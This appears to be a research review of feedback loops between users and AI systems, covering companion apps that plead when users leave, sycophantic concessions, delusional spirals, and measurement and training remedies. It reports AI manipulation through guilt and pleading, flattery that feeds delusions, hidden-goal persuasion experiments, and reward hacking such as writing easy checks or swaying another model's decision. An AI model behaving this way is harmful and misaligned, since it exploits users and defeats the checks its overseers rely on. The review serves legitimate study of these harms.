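A person and an AI system could form a coercive cycle in two ways. A companion app could plead with someone who says goodbye, and the person could give in by staying. Or a person could object to a chatbot's answer until the chatbot changes it. The table applies the five tests from family research to both cases.

| Test | App pleads, person stays | Person objects, chatbot changes its answer |
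|---|---|---|
| The pressure stops when the other side yields | Untested: the experiments measured how long people stayed, not whether the pleas stopped | Untested: scripted users kept objecting whatever the chatbot replied |
| Yielding grows because it brings relief | Untested: each person had only one conversation | Suggested: training can reward agreement, though perhaps through approval and not through an end to complaints |
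| Pressure grows more than milder alternatives | Untested, but a mild hook held people longer than harsh pleas | Contradicted for emotional appeals, which worked no better than plain repetition; untested for insults |
| Both sides change because of the exchange | Untested: nobody outside the companies knows where the pleas come from | Untested: training changes chatbots, but no study has followed its effect on how users object |
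| Intensity rises from one episode to the next | Untested | Untested |

### Apps that answer a goodbye with a plea

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and more than half of the longest conversations did. An app can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that an engaged user is about to leave.

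The researchers then audited six companion apps, sending 200 farewells to each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before each farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, pleading or other emotional pressure, ranging from 14% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that most of its companion apps expressed sadness or prompted users to re-engage and defend their decision, but it relied on single messages.

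De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

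| Reply to the farewell | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Needy plea: it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

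People stayed longer after each of the five manipulative replies than after the neutral one. This supports one of the growth conditions in the simple model, that people stay more after a plea than after a plain reply. But the averages probably hide large differences between people. Stays after the needy plea averaged 42 seconds with a standard deviation of 91 seconds, which suggests that most people left almost at once and a few stayed for minutes.

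The researchers asked how people had felt after the reply and estimated which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they were writing short protests. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and 75% of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm.

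Few of these people gave in as a parent in a supermarket does. Someone who stays to hear "one more thing" gets an answer, which is positive reinforcement if it makes them stay again. Replying "weirdo" isn't giving in, but an app that counts messages would record it as a success. That case is closer to the other explanation of children's misbehaviour, in which scolding can sustain the behaviour because it is a reliable reaction.

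It is also unclear whether staying in the conversation brings relief. One participant kept reassuring a chatbot that pleaded repeatedly, even though pressing the button to end the conversation would have stopped the pleas at once.

An app that learned from people's reactions should also favour the hook over harsher pleas. The hook held people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit, whereas restraint and neediness held them for less time and made them much more inclined to quit. That could change with repetition. Someone who has stayed twenty times for "one more thing" and heard nothing interesting will presumably stop being curious, and harsher pleas might then work better by comparison. The experiments can't show this, since each person said goodbye only once, on instruction, to a chatbot they had just met.

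### Did the apps learn to plead?

The audit can't show whether apps learned from their users to plead. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pleas come from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that manipulative replies can be deliberate or accidental.

The audit used new accounts or new conversations, and the pleas came after only four exchanges, so the apps had not learned to plead from the person leaving, though they could have learned it from earlier users. Flourish made no pleas, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to plead. But Flourish may differ from the other apps in its instructions, training and business model, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

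Some of the pleas may come from what users wrote. Character.ai has millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular ones. A possessive boyfriend character may plead because somebody described him as possessive. If such characters attract more conversations, they will rise in the rankings and reach more people, even if no one trains a model on the results. That would be selection by users' reactions, much like a company keeping the version of its product that performs best.

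Much of what keeps people talking to AI companions isn't unpleasant. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. One companion told a user who was leaving for school to enjoy the day and report back that night. *Playing Games with My Heart* describes Replika's avatar expressing pleasure when the user buys things for it. If these replies bring people back or make them spend more, that is positive reinforcement, not coercion.

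### Chatbots that give in to objections

A chatbot may abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in eight recent models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The table shows how often the models agreed with the user at the end, excluding conversations in which they agreed from the start.

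| What the user pushed | Models that agreed |
|---|---|
| A wrong fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, which one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, which takes four or more clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave in 35.5% of the time on hard puzzles they usually got wrong, but only 3.5% of the time on those they usually got right. When a model has no good answer and adopts a confident user's, it is more like someone deferring to a person who seems to know than like a parent worn down by a child. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any puzzle or set of equations.

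A coercive cycle depends most on whether harsher pressure works better than milder pressure, and in this study it didn't. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments, so a user who learned from these results would just repeat the answer.

Repeating an objection had little additional effect either. The models gave in for good after the first objection in about 11% of conversations, after the second in another 1.2%, and after the third in another 0.9%. Unlike a parent who gives in only to the worse tantrums, these models mostly gave in at once or not at all, so users had little reason to escalate. However, the emotional appeals expressed joy, despair, anxiety or relief, and the study did not test insults or threats.

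A model is also sometimes right to give in, because the user may have spotted a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that had enough room to reason corrected their own errors after pushback more often than they abandoned correct answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in short factual answers, challenges that offered no new information made models drop correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. The results may differ because more reasoning can fix an algebra mistake but can't supply a date the model never learned. When reasoning can fix the mistake, learning to insist is useful to the user.

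### Do users learn to complain, insist or insult?

A coercive cycle also requires users to press more often because pressing works. There is very little evidence on this. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individual habits barely changed. People's messages became 6–10% more complex, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. Most of the population-wide trends came from new users who behaved differently from the start.

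This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly learn how to handle a chatbot. But Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure complaints or insults, and an average could hide a minority who learned to pressure the chatbot. They also found that users settled on a narrower range of tasks over time, perhaps because they kept doing what had worked.

Rudeness doesn't seem to reliably get people better answers from AI systems. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of about two questions, which few users would notice through trial and error. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, reviews earlier tests in which very rude prompts often lowered accuracy, and warns that the effect of tone depends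 on the model.

*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" in which rude prompts bring worse answers and users then become ruder. The researchers give this as an impression that prompted their study, not as one of its results. Even if the impression is right, it doesn't fit coercion theory, because users would be getting ruder out of frustration with the worse answers, not because rudeness had worked.

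Chatbots also tend not to answer hostility with hostility. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online. Some of these people tried to manipulate or demean the chatbots, which never replied with anger or frustration. In families, by contrast, both sides may shout, and each can learn that shouting works.

Some users adapt to a chatbot that gives in too easily by trying to avoid or offset its agreeableness, the opposite of what happens in a coercive cycle. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people described wording their questions neutrally, instructing the chatbot to push back, ignoring the flattering parts of its replies or moving to a competitor. One user had noticed that ChatGPT warned them off bananas when they described a bad reaction to one, but gave a balanced answer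 when they asked about the benefits and drawbacks.

Coding assistants may be the best place to look for users who learn to pressure an AI system, because developers object to their work often and for visible reasons. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts this pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions by combining an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection with another collection. Researchers could use records like these to test whether developers whose rejections succeed go on to reject more. Pushback doesn't always succeed. In one SWE-chat session, the assistant kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

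### Spirals of mutual approval

One alarming form of escalation between people and chatbots involves little pressure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many believed they had made a scientific breakthrough or that the chatbot was conscious. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

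More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This may be because romance kept people talking or because people who were already absorbed turned to romance.

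Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people with such experiences to estimate who influenced whom. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and modelled how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones. This effect fades over time, but the effects of several messages can add up. The table gives the size of the effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

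| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until half has faded | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The person had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the person. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's on its own later messages. Once it had called a theory historic, it tended to keep doing so. The model fitted the logs clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's effect on the person.

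This is good evidence that the two sides' messages depended on each other in these conversations, but weaker evidence that either side's messages caused the other's. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could have affected both what a person wrote and how long the spiral lasted. All 19 people came to the researchers because something had gone wrong, so the results can't show how a typical conversation develops.

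*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that such a spiral can happen even to someone who isn't gullible. The simulated person is unsure about a question, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In each round, the person voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. A sycophantic reply gives the claim that best supports that opinion, whether or not the claim is true. The person assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

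With the numbers in the simulation, each supporting claim multiplies the person's odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a surplus of twelve such claims gives odds of

1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

or more than 99% confidence. The more confident the person becomes, the more often they voice that opinion, and the more support they get. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated people became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point in 100 rounds. A chatbot that made up evidence at random misled fewer people than one that tailored it to their opinions. Allowing the chatbot to use only true facts, or warning the person about sycophancy, reduced the number of spirals but did not end them.

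These spirals escalate, but they aren't coercive, because neither side is ending something unpleasant. A person in one of these conversations can make a larger claim because the last one succeeded, whereas a child screams louder because quieter screams failed. The simulation involves no reinforcement, since the simulated person gets no pleasure from agreement and the chatbot never learns, yet beliefs still escalate. Real users may also find the praise rewarding, which would give them another reason to continue. Praise also gives them little reason to complain, while someone under pressure has a motive to get away.

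### Where the comparison with families breaks down

A parent gives in to a child partly because the quiet that follows is a relief. A chatbot probably feels no such relief. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that Google's Gemma models wrote increasingly distressed replies when users kept telling them they had failed. The replies' distress grew much less when the models couldn't see their own earlier answers. These results show that repeated criticism changes what a model writes, but not that the model suffers or that giving in would make it feel better.

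The reply to this objection is that reinforcement, as Skinner defined it, needs only a change in behaviour, which training can produce without any feeling. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Shapira and colleagues showing that training models to match people's preferences amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favours agreeing with people over correcting them.

This reply works for reinforcement in general, but it makes negative reinforcement hard to identify in a program. Suppose training scores a complaint as −1 and silence as 0. If an engineer adds 1 to both scores, silence becomes a reward and a complaint scores 0, but a method that compares each answer with the average of a group would still train the same chatbot. Whether the program is escaping something bad or gaining something good therefore depends only on how the engineer writes the numbers. We can still call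 the user's behaviour coercive if complaints make the chatbot give in and giving in ends the complaints. This difficulty doesn't arise when the app pleads with a person, because the person can feel relief when the pleading stops.

A child who screams trains their own parents, but a user who complains contributes only a tiny part of the training data for a model that serves millions and may not change for weeks. The user can learn during that time, while the chatbot can adjust only to the conversation and any notes it keeps. A developer can also replace a compliant model with a firmer one overnight.

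Finally, users can leave, unlike a small child. This should limit how unpleasant an app can become, as the ratings of the needy and restraining replies suggest. But leaving may be harder for some people than for others. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 young adults and found that most resisted manipulative replies they found deceptive, while a smaller group accepted or even preferred replies they found comforting or entertaining. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that users who leave a companion they are attached to lose a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them. The paper predicts that pleas will hold people longer as their attachment grows. If so, guilt might matter after a year with a companion, even though it didn't after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar one.

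## How to detect mutual reinforcement

Nobody has yet followed a pleading app and its users long enough to see whether each is changing the other. Researchers could study the human side with five kinds of measurement, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How often people stay after each kind of reply, counted from logs | Which replies go with staying | Whether the replies cause people to stay |
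| Change in those frequencies over weeks | That something has changed | Whether the people, the app or the mix of users changed |
| Replies chosen at random | Whether a plea makes people stay now | Whether earlier pleas taught them to stay |
| Yoked control | Whether staying grows because of what follows it | Whether the change lasts |
| Long-term holdout group | Whether months of exposure changed people | Which part of the experience changed them |

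### Reading a log

Suppose a researcher obtains two weeks of logs from a companion app, with 1,000 goodbyes in each week.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleas that kept the person | 60 of 200 (30%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| Plain replies that kept the person | 160 of 800 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points |

In the first week, pleading is reinforced one and a half times as often as a plain reply. This doesn't show that pleas make people stay, because the app may plead mostly on evenings when people are in the mood to talk.

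By week 8 the app pleads more and people give in more. We would expect this if each were reinforcing the other, but the app could also produce exactly these figures by getting better at choosing whom to plead with, even if no user ever changed. Suppose 400 of each week's goodbyes come from people who stay after 60% of pleas, and 600 come from people who stay after 10%. Both groups stay after 20% of plain replies.

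| | Pleas to the easily persuaded | Pleas to the rest | Pleas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, pleas spread evenly | 80 | 120 | 48 + 12 = 60 |
| Week 8, pleas aimed | 350 | 150 | 210 + 15 = 225 |

In this case the app has learned from people's reactions, but the people have learned nothing.

Targeting alone can't explain why the total number of stays rose from 220 to 325. If the same people were saying goodbye and pleas had no effect on any of them, aiming pleas at those who would have stayed anyway would have made the pleas look more successful, but the total would have remained at about 220. So either pleas work on some people or different people were saying goodbye.

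The researcher could test whether people have become more likely to give in, or the app has only been choosing people who already were, by tossing a coin at each of 1,000 goodbyes in week 8 to decide between a plea and a plain reply. If the app had only been choosing its targets, about 150 of 500 pleas would work, and the gap between pleas and plain replies would fall back to 10 points. If people in general had become more likely to give in, about 225 would work and the gap would stay at 25 points. Chance would seldom move either gap by more than six points, provided the goodbyes are independent. The researcher should also toss the coin in week 1, because the original 10-point gap could be partly due to the app's choice of targets.

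Real logs have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in risky conversations that roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. The researchers suggest that a new model may also change who uses the chatbot, who rates it and how people behave with it.

### Randomising each reply

Health researchers already randomise messages in this way in micro-randomised trials. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to move. Five times a day for six weeks, the app decided at random whether to send each of 37 people a suggestion, such as taking a short walk. It sent one with a probability of 60%, except at unsuitable moments, such as when the person might be driving.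 The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next half hour.

On average, a suggestion raised the count by about 14%, which fell just short of statistical significance. But the effect shrank from about 66% on the first day to 16% midway through the trial, and the straight line the researchers fitted reaches zero after about four weeks. If pleas wore off in the same way, the gap in the companion app's log would shrink.

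The effect of a message also depends on how many came before it. Qian and colleagues point out that a suggestion might do almost nothing for people who get four a day but work well for people who get one every other day. Tossing a coin at every goodbye to decide whether the app pleads therefore measures the effect of a plea on people who hear one at half of their goodbyes. If the app normally pleads after one goodbye in twenty, the researcher should randomise pleas at close to that rate.

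### Separating reinforcement from exposure

If randomised pleas work better in week 8 than in week 1, people may have learned to stay because staying was rewarded. But two months of pleading might instead have made them fonder of the app, or more worried about it, regardless of how they responded.

A yoked control can test whether relief from an app's pleading reinforces a user's staying. Suppose researchers pair two users, Iris and Sam. When Iris says goodbye, her app pleads until she agrees to stay for a minute, and then stops. Sam's app pleads for exactly as long as hers did that evening, whatever he does. Both get the same relief when the pleading ends, but only Iris can end it by staying. If people in Iris's position end up staying more often than people in Sam's, relief is probably reinforcing their staying. Knox and colleagues used a yoked group in their Tetris experiment for the same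 reason.

The comparison can still go wrong. If Iris is stubborn, Sam has to sit through long pleas that he can't stop and may delete the app. The yoked group would then lose its least patient members. Researchers might also struggle to justify two months of guilt-tripping, so they would probably need something milder, such as a repeated question.

Yoking is easier to do with the app than with its users, because engineers control the app's rewards. They could reward one copy of the app whenever its user stays and give a second copy the same rewards at the same moments, regardless of what it has just written. If only the first copy starts to plead more, then the user's staying reinforces pleading.

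### How Google measured what users had learned

Companies often keep a holdout group of users on the old version of a product while others get the new one. If the groups differ after three months, the cause could be the version they are using or a lasting change in the people. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they separated these two causes at Google.

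Researchers wanted to know whether the ads on Google's search page change people's willingness to click on ads in general. They randomly divided users, identified by browser cookies, into groups and showed the groups different amounts of advertising, typically for about three months. A page with more ads offers more to click on, so the researchers couldn't tell from clicks during this period what people had learned. They then showed the groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before.

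This method produces no result until the three months are over, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the experimental version to a new random sample of users who saw the usual ads on other days. These people saw the same pages as the long-term experimental group but weren't used to them. The researchers compared the two groups every day to track the learning as it happened.

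*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) tracks ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, at a similar pace. The paper attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to. Poor ads taught people to ignore ads, which resembles extinction, and good ones made people more willing to click.

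Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. A short test might have favoured more ads, because users click more at first and only lose interest later.

This is strong evidence that people learn from what a system shows them. But people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since there is no reason to expect such a bias to depend on ad quality. They measured learning only in whole groups, so they can't tell which individuals changed. Engineers cut the ads after reading the results, so the study also doesn't show a learning agent responding to its users.

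The same design would suit the companion app. For eight weeks, researchers could give one group a version that never pleads while the other group uses the version that does. They could then move everyone to the same version and randomise whether it pleads in each reply. If people who were used to pleas stayed after 45% of the new ones, and the others stayed after only 30%, the earlier pleas had changed how people respond.

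### When the two versions share data

A comparison between groups can fail if the two versions learn from each other's users. For example, the version that never pleads might start pleading if it trains on everyone's conversations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They argue that an experiment should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress any loop between the two.

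In a test on a large recommender system, some countries got an algorithm that favoured recent posts and others kept the usual one. Among the countries that kept the usual algorithm, people engaged more with recent posts if their country's viewing had overlapped more with that of the test countries beforehand. This suggests that the usual algorithm had learned from users of the new one, which would bias a comparison between the two.

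One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. But a recommender with less data makes worse recommendations, and the version with fewer users may be affected more. Another remedy is to assign groups of similar users to the same version, so that less information crosses between versions. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete separation is often infeasible.

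### Testing whether the agent has changed

To find out whether the app itself has changed, researchers could keep the users constant by sending the same scripted goodbyes to saved versions from week 1 and week 8. If the later version pleads more, the app has changed. To learn whether people's reactions caused the change, they would also need a version trained the same way but without a reward when users stay. Meta did something similar when it compared versions that gave different weights to hearts.

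The scripts should cover different types of user in equal numbers. If only 2% of users are susceptible, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 200 scripts drawn at random would include about four such users. A better approach is to write 100 pairs of messages that differ only in signs of susceptibility and compare the replies within each pair.

They should also keep the app's instructions the same. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, each with a simulated user who had a particular personality and weaknesses. In one experiment, they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user dependent. Its score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 on a ten-point scale, and fell by 1.41 when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. Rewriting the instructions between two releases could therefore produce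 a change that looks like the result of training.

Each conversation lasted four turns, and attempts to create dependence or use emotional blackmail came mainly in the later turns. A test that sends a single message could miss these attempts.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

An app that pleads more often isn't necessarily better at keeping people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how well they worked. In nine studies by Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning them over to one of two funds. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had the same goal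 but instructions not to deceive. The rest read one-sided information on cards.

Participants rated their views before and after the conversation, then decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers explained afterwards that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious. For the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

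The version of the model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to act. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate was more effective on only some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

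The model influenced financial choices most and health choices least. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not hold for users elsewhere.

*CogManip* also found that the most common tactics weren't the most effective. Flattering feedback was one of the most frequent tactics, but it was only weakly related to how well the simulated user resisted. The steepest loss of resistance was associated with fabricated facts and false claims of authority, which were rare.

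The two studies have conflicting results on manipulation overall. In *CogManip*, heavier manipulation went with much weaker resistance (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail had one of the strongest links. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with real people, more manipulation often made no difference, and appeals to guilt went with less persuasion. One possible reason is that GPT-4o both played the user and graded the conversations in *CogManip*. When it found a conversation manipulative, it may also have been more likely to judge that the user gave in. Simulated users are useful for counting tactics, but experiments with real people are a better way to test whether those tactics work.

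Neither study shows what models learned from their users, because the researchers compared different models or different instructions. A developer could look for such learning by repeating both measurements on successive versions of one model. Counting tactics would not detect manipulation that became more effective without becoming more frequent.

### Why a loop could go unnoticed

A large change in a few people may barely affect an average. Suppose 2% of users used to stay after 30% of pleas and now stay after 90%, and nobody else changes. The overall rate rises by only 1.2 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 500 pleas. Randomising many replies to the same person helps a little. Someone who says goodbye every evening for eight weeks provides 56 comparisons, enough to detect a very large effect on that person but not a ten-point one.

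Short trials would have made the HeartSteps suggestions look more effective than they later were, but they can also miss effects that build up slowly. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Over this period, listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a short trial would have suggested. Feelings can also build up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points a week.

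*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes Microsoft's quicker method of looking for learning. Researchers test whether the effect of a change grows or shrinks during an experiment, and if the trend is gradual, they can project it forward. But seasonal effects can look like learning. If pleas to stay work better in December because people are lonely at Christmas, users could appear to be learning to stay.

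Users who leave create another problem, which *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) illustrates with advertising. Clicks per active user can look unchanged in the long run even when total engagement has fallen because fewer people are still active. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people an app that pleads with them to stay and another 1,000 an app that doesn't. After a year, 700 and 900 of them remain, and three times a week each remaining user says goodbye but keeps using the app. The apps look the same per active user, but the weekly totals are 2,100 and 2,700. The researchers should count everyone they assigned to each app, including those who quit.

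Mutual reinforcement may affect the measure of success. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that people search more when a search engine gives them worse results, so a company that counts searches could mistake the damage for an improvement until people start to leave. Similarly, if a flattering chatbot gradually teaches people to expect flattery, they may rate it higher even though its advice is no better. Researchers could check this by asking new and long-standing users to rate the same replies. They should randomly assign who starts early and who starts late, because people who stick with a chatbot for months probably liked it more from the beginning.

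People's own accounts can miss harm too. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who realised a month later that they had let the chatbot make a moral decision for them would not appear in the results.

Most of the data that could settle these questions belongs to companies, and even their own researchers may see only part of it. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in rated conversations, which may over-represent problems. They published their classification prompts, which other companies could use on their own data. Outside researchers can send scripted messages to an app or ask users to donate their logs, but they usually can't randomise the app's replies or see what its training rewards. They could instead build their own AI companion and train it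 on volunteers' reactions, which would let them control both its replies and how it is trained.

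## Ways to interrupt the loop

Developers can weaken the loop by changing what an agent's training rewards, whose reactions count, or when people give them. Users can change how they respond, and lawmakers can ban some designs. Williams and colleagues tried filters and extra safety examples, but these often failed because the chatbot could still earn more reward by exploiting its users.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

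In the earlier podcast example, the app's recommendations can lead to more finished episodes by two routes:

- recommendation → an episode that suits Nadia's tastes → a finished episode
- recommendation → a change in Nadia's tastes → more finished episodes later

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for what it achieves by acceptable routes. Under this objective, the app would earn reward for suiting Nadia's tastes but not for changing them. Its reward would be based on an estimate of how many episodes she would finish if her tastes developed without the app's influence, or stayed as they are now.

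With the earlier numbers, if the app played twenty true-crime episodes in a row, Nadia would finish about 13 because she would come to like them more. She would finish only 10 of twenty history episodes, so long-horizon training favours true crime. If the calculation holds her current tastes fixed, each true-crime episode counts for 0.3 and the total drops to 6, so the app plays history. If a friend later gets her interested in true crime, the calculation starts from her new tastes and the app can follow them. This objective only removes the app's reward for changing her tastes, while a penalty on preference shifts would discourage change itself.

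The paper illustrates this with a toy example in which a person blocks an agent's short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, because its objective is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

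Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, again with population-based training. The method scored each recommender by how well it would have done if readers' interests had not responded to it. This slowed the drift in interests without noticeably reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Readers' loyalty to the site changed as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service.

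Interests still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive is enough only if the agent's ordinary behaviour does little harm as a side effect.

The method also needs an estimate of how people would have changed without the agent. Experiments can't provide that estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions, so a company would probably have to simulate its users. Someone must also decide which changes should earn no credit, which is partly a moral question.

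### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Another approach trains the agent to look only one step ahead and leaves the foresight to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give each action a reward of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what actually happens. If a companion app pleads with someone who is leaving, for example, the overseer would judge whether the plea is likely to do the person good. The app would earn nothing extra if the plea turned out to bring the person back every night for a month.

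In one test, a language model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write checks so easy that a bad program could pass them. The model trained with approval earned less reward, but its programs did better on thorough checks that it hadn't written. In a simple grid world that compared agents with short and long horizons, only those with a long horizon learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice.

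The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one test, a model summarised loan applications and another decided whether to grant the loans. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the second model's decision, the first learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summaries.

None of these tests involved people who could change. The method also can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. Another drawback is that an agent can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. For this reason, and because the risks seemed limited, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of January 2025.

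Training the agent only on short-term reward removes its incentive to change people's tastes for the sake of later reward. Their tastes can still drift, as Nadia's did towards history, and choosing between versions of the agent by long-term use can restore the incentive. An overseer could reduce the drift by approving of some variety, but only if they noticed that the app never played music.

### Rating advice after its consequences

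People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic, for example by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs, then show this outcome before asking for a rating.

During training, a language model played the customers. The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who had to choose among products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirements, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the product.

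| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
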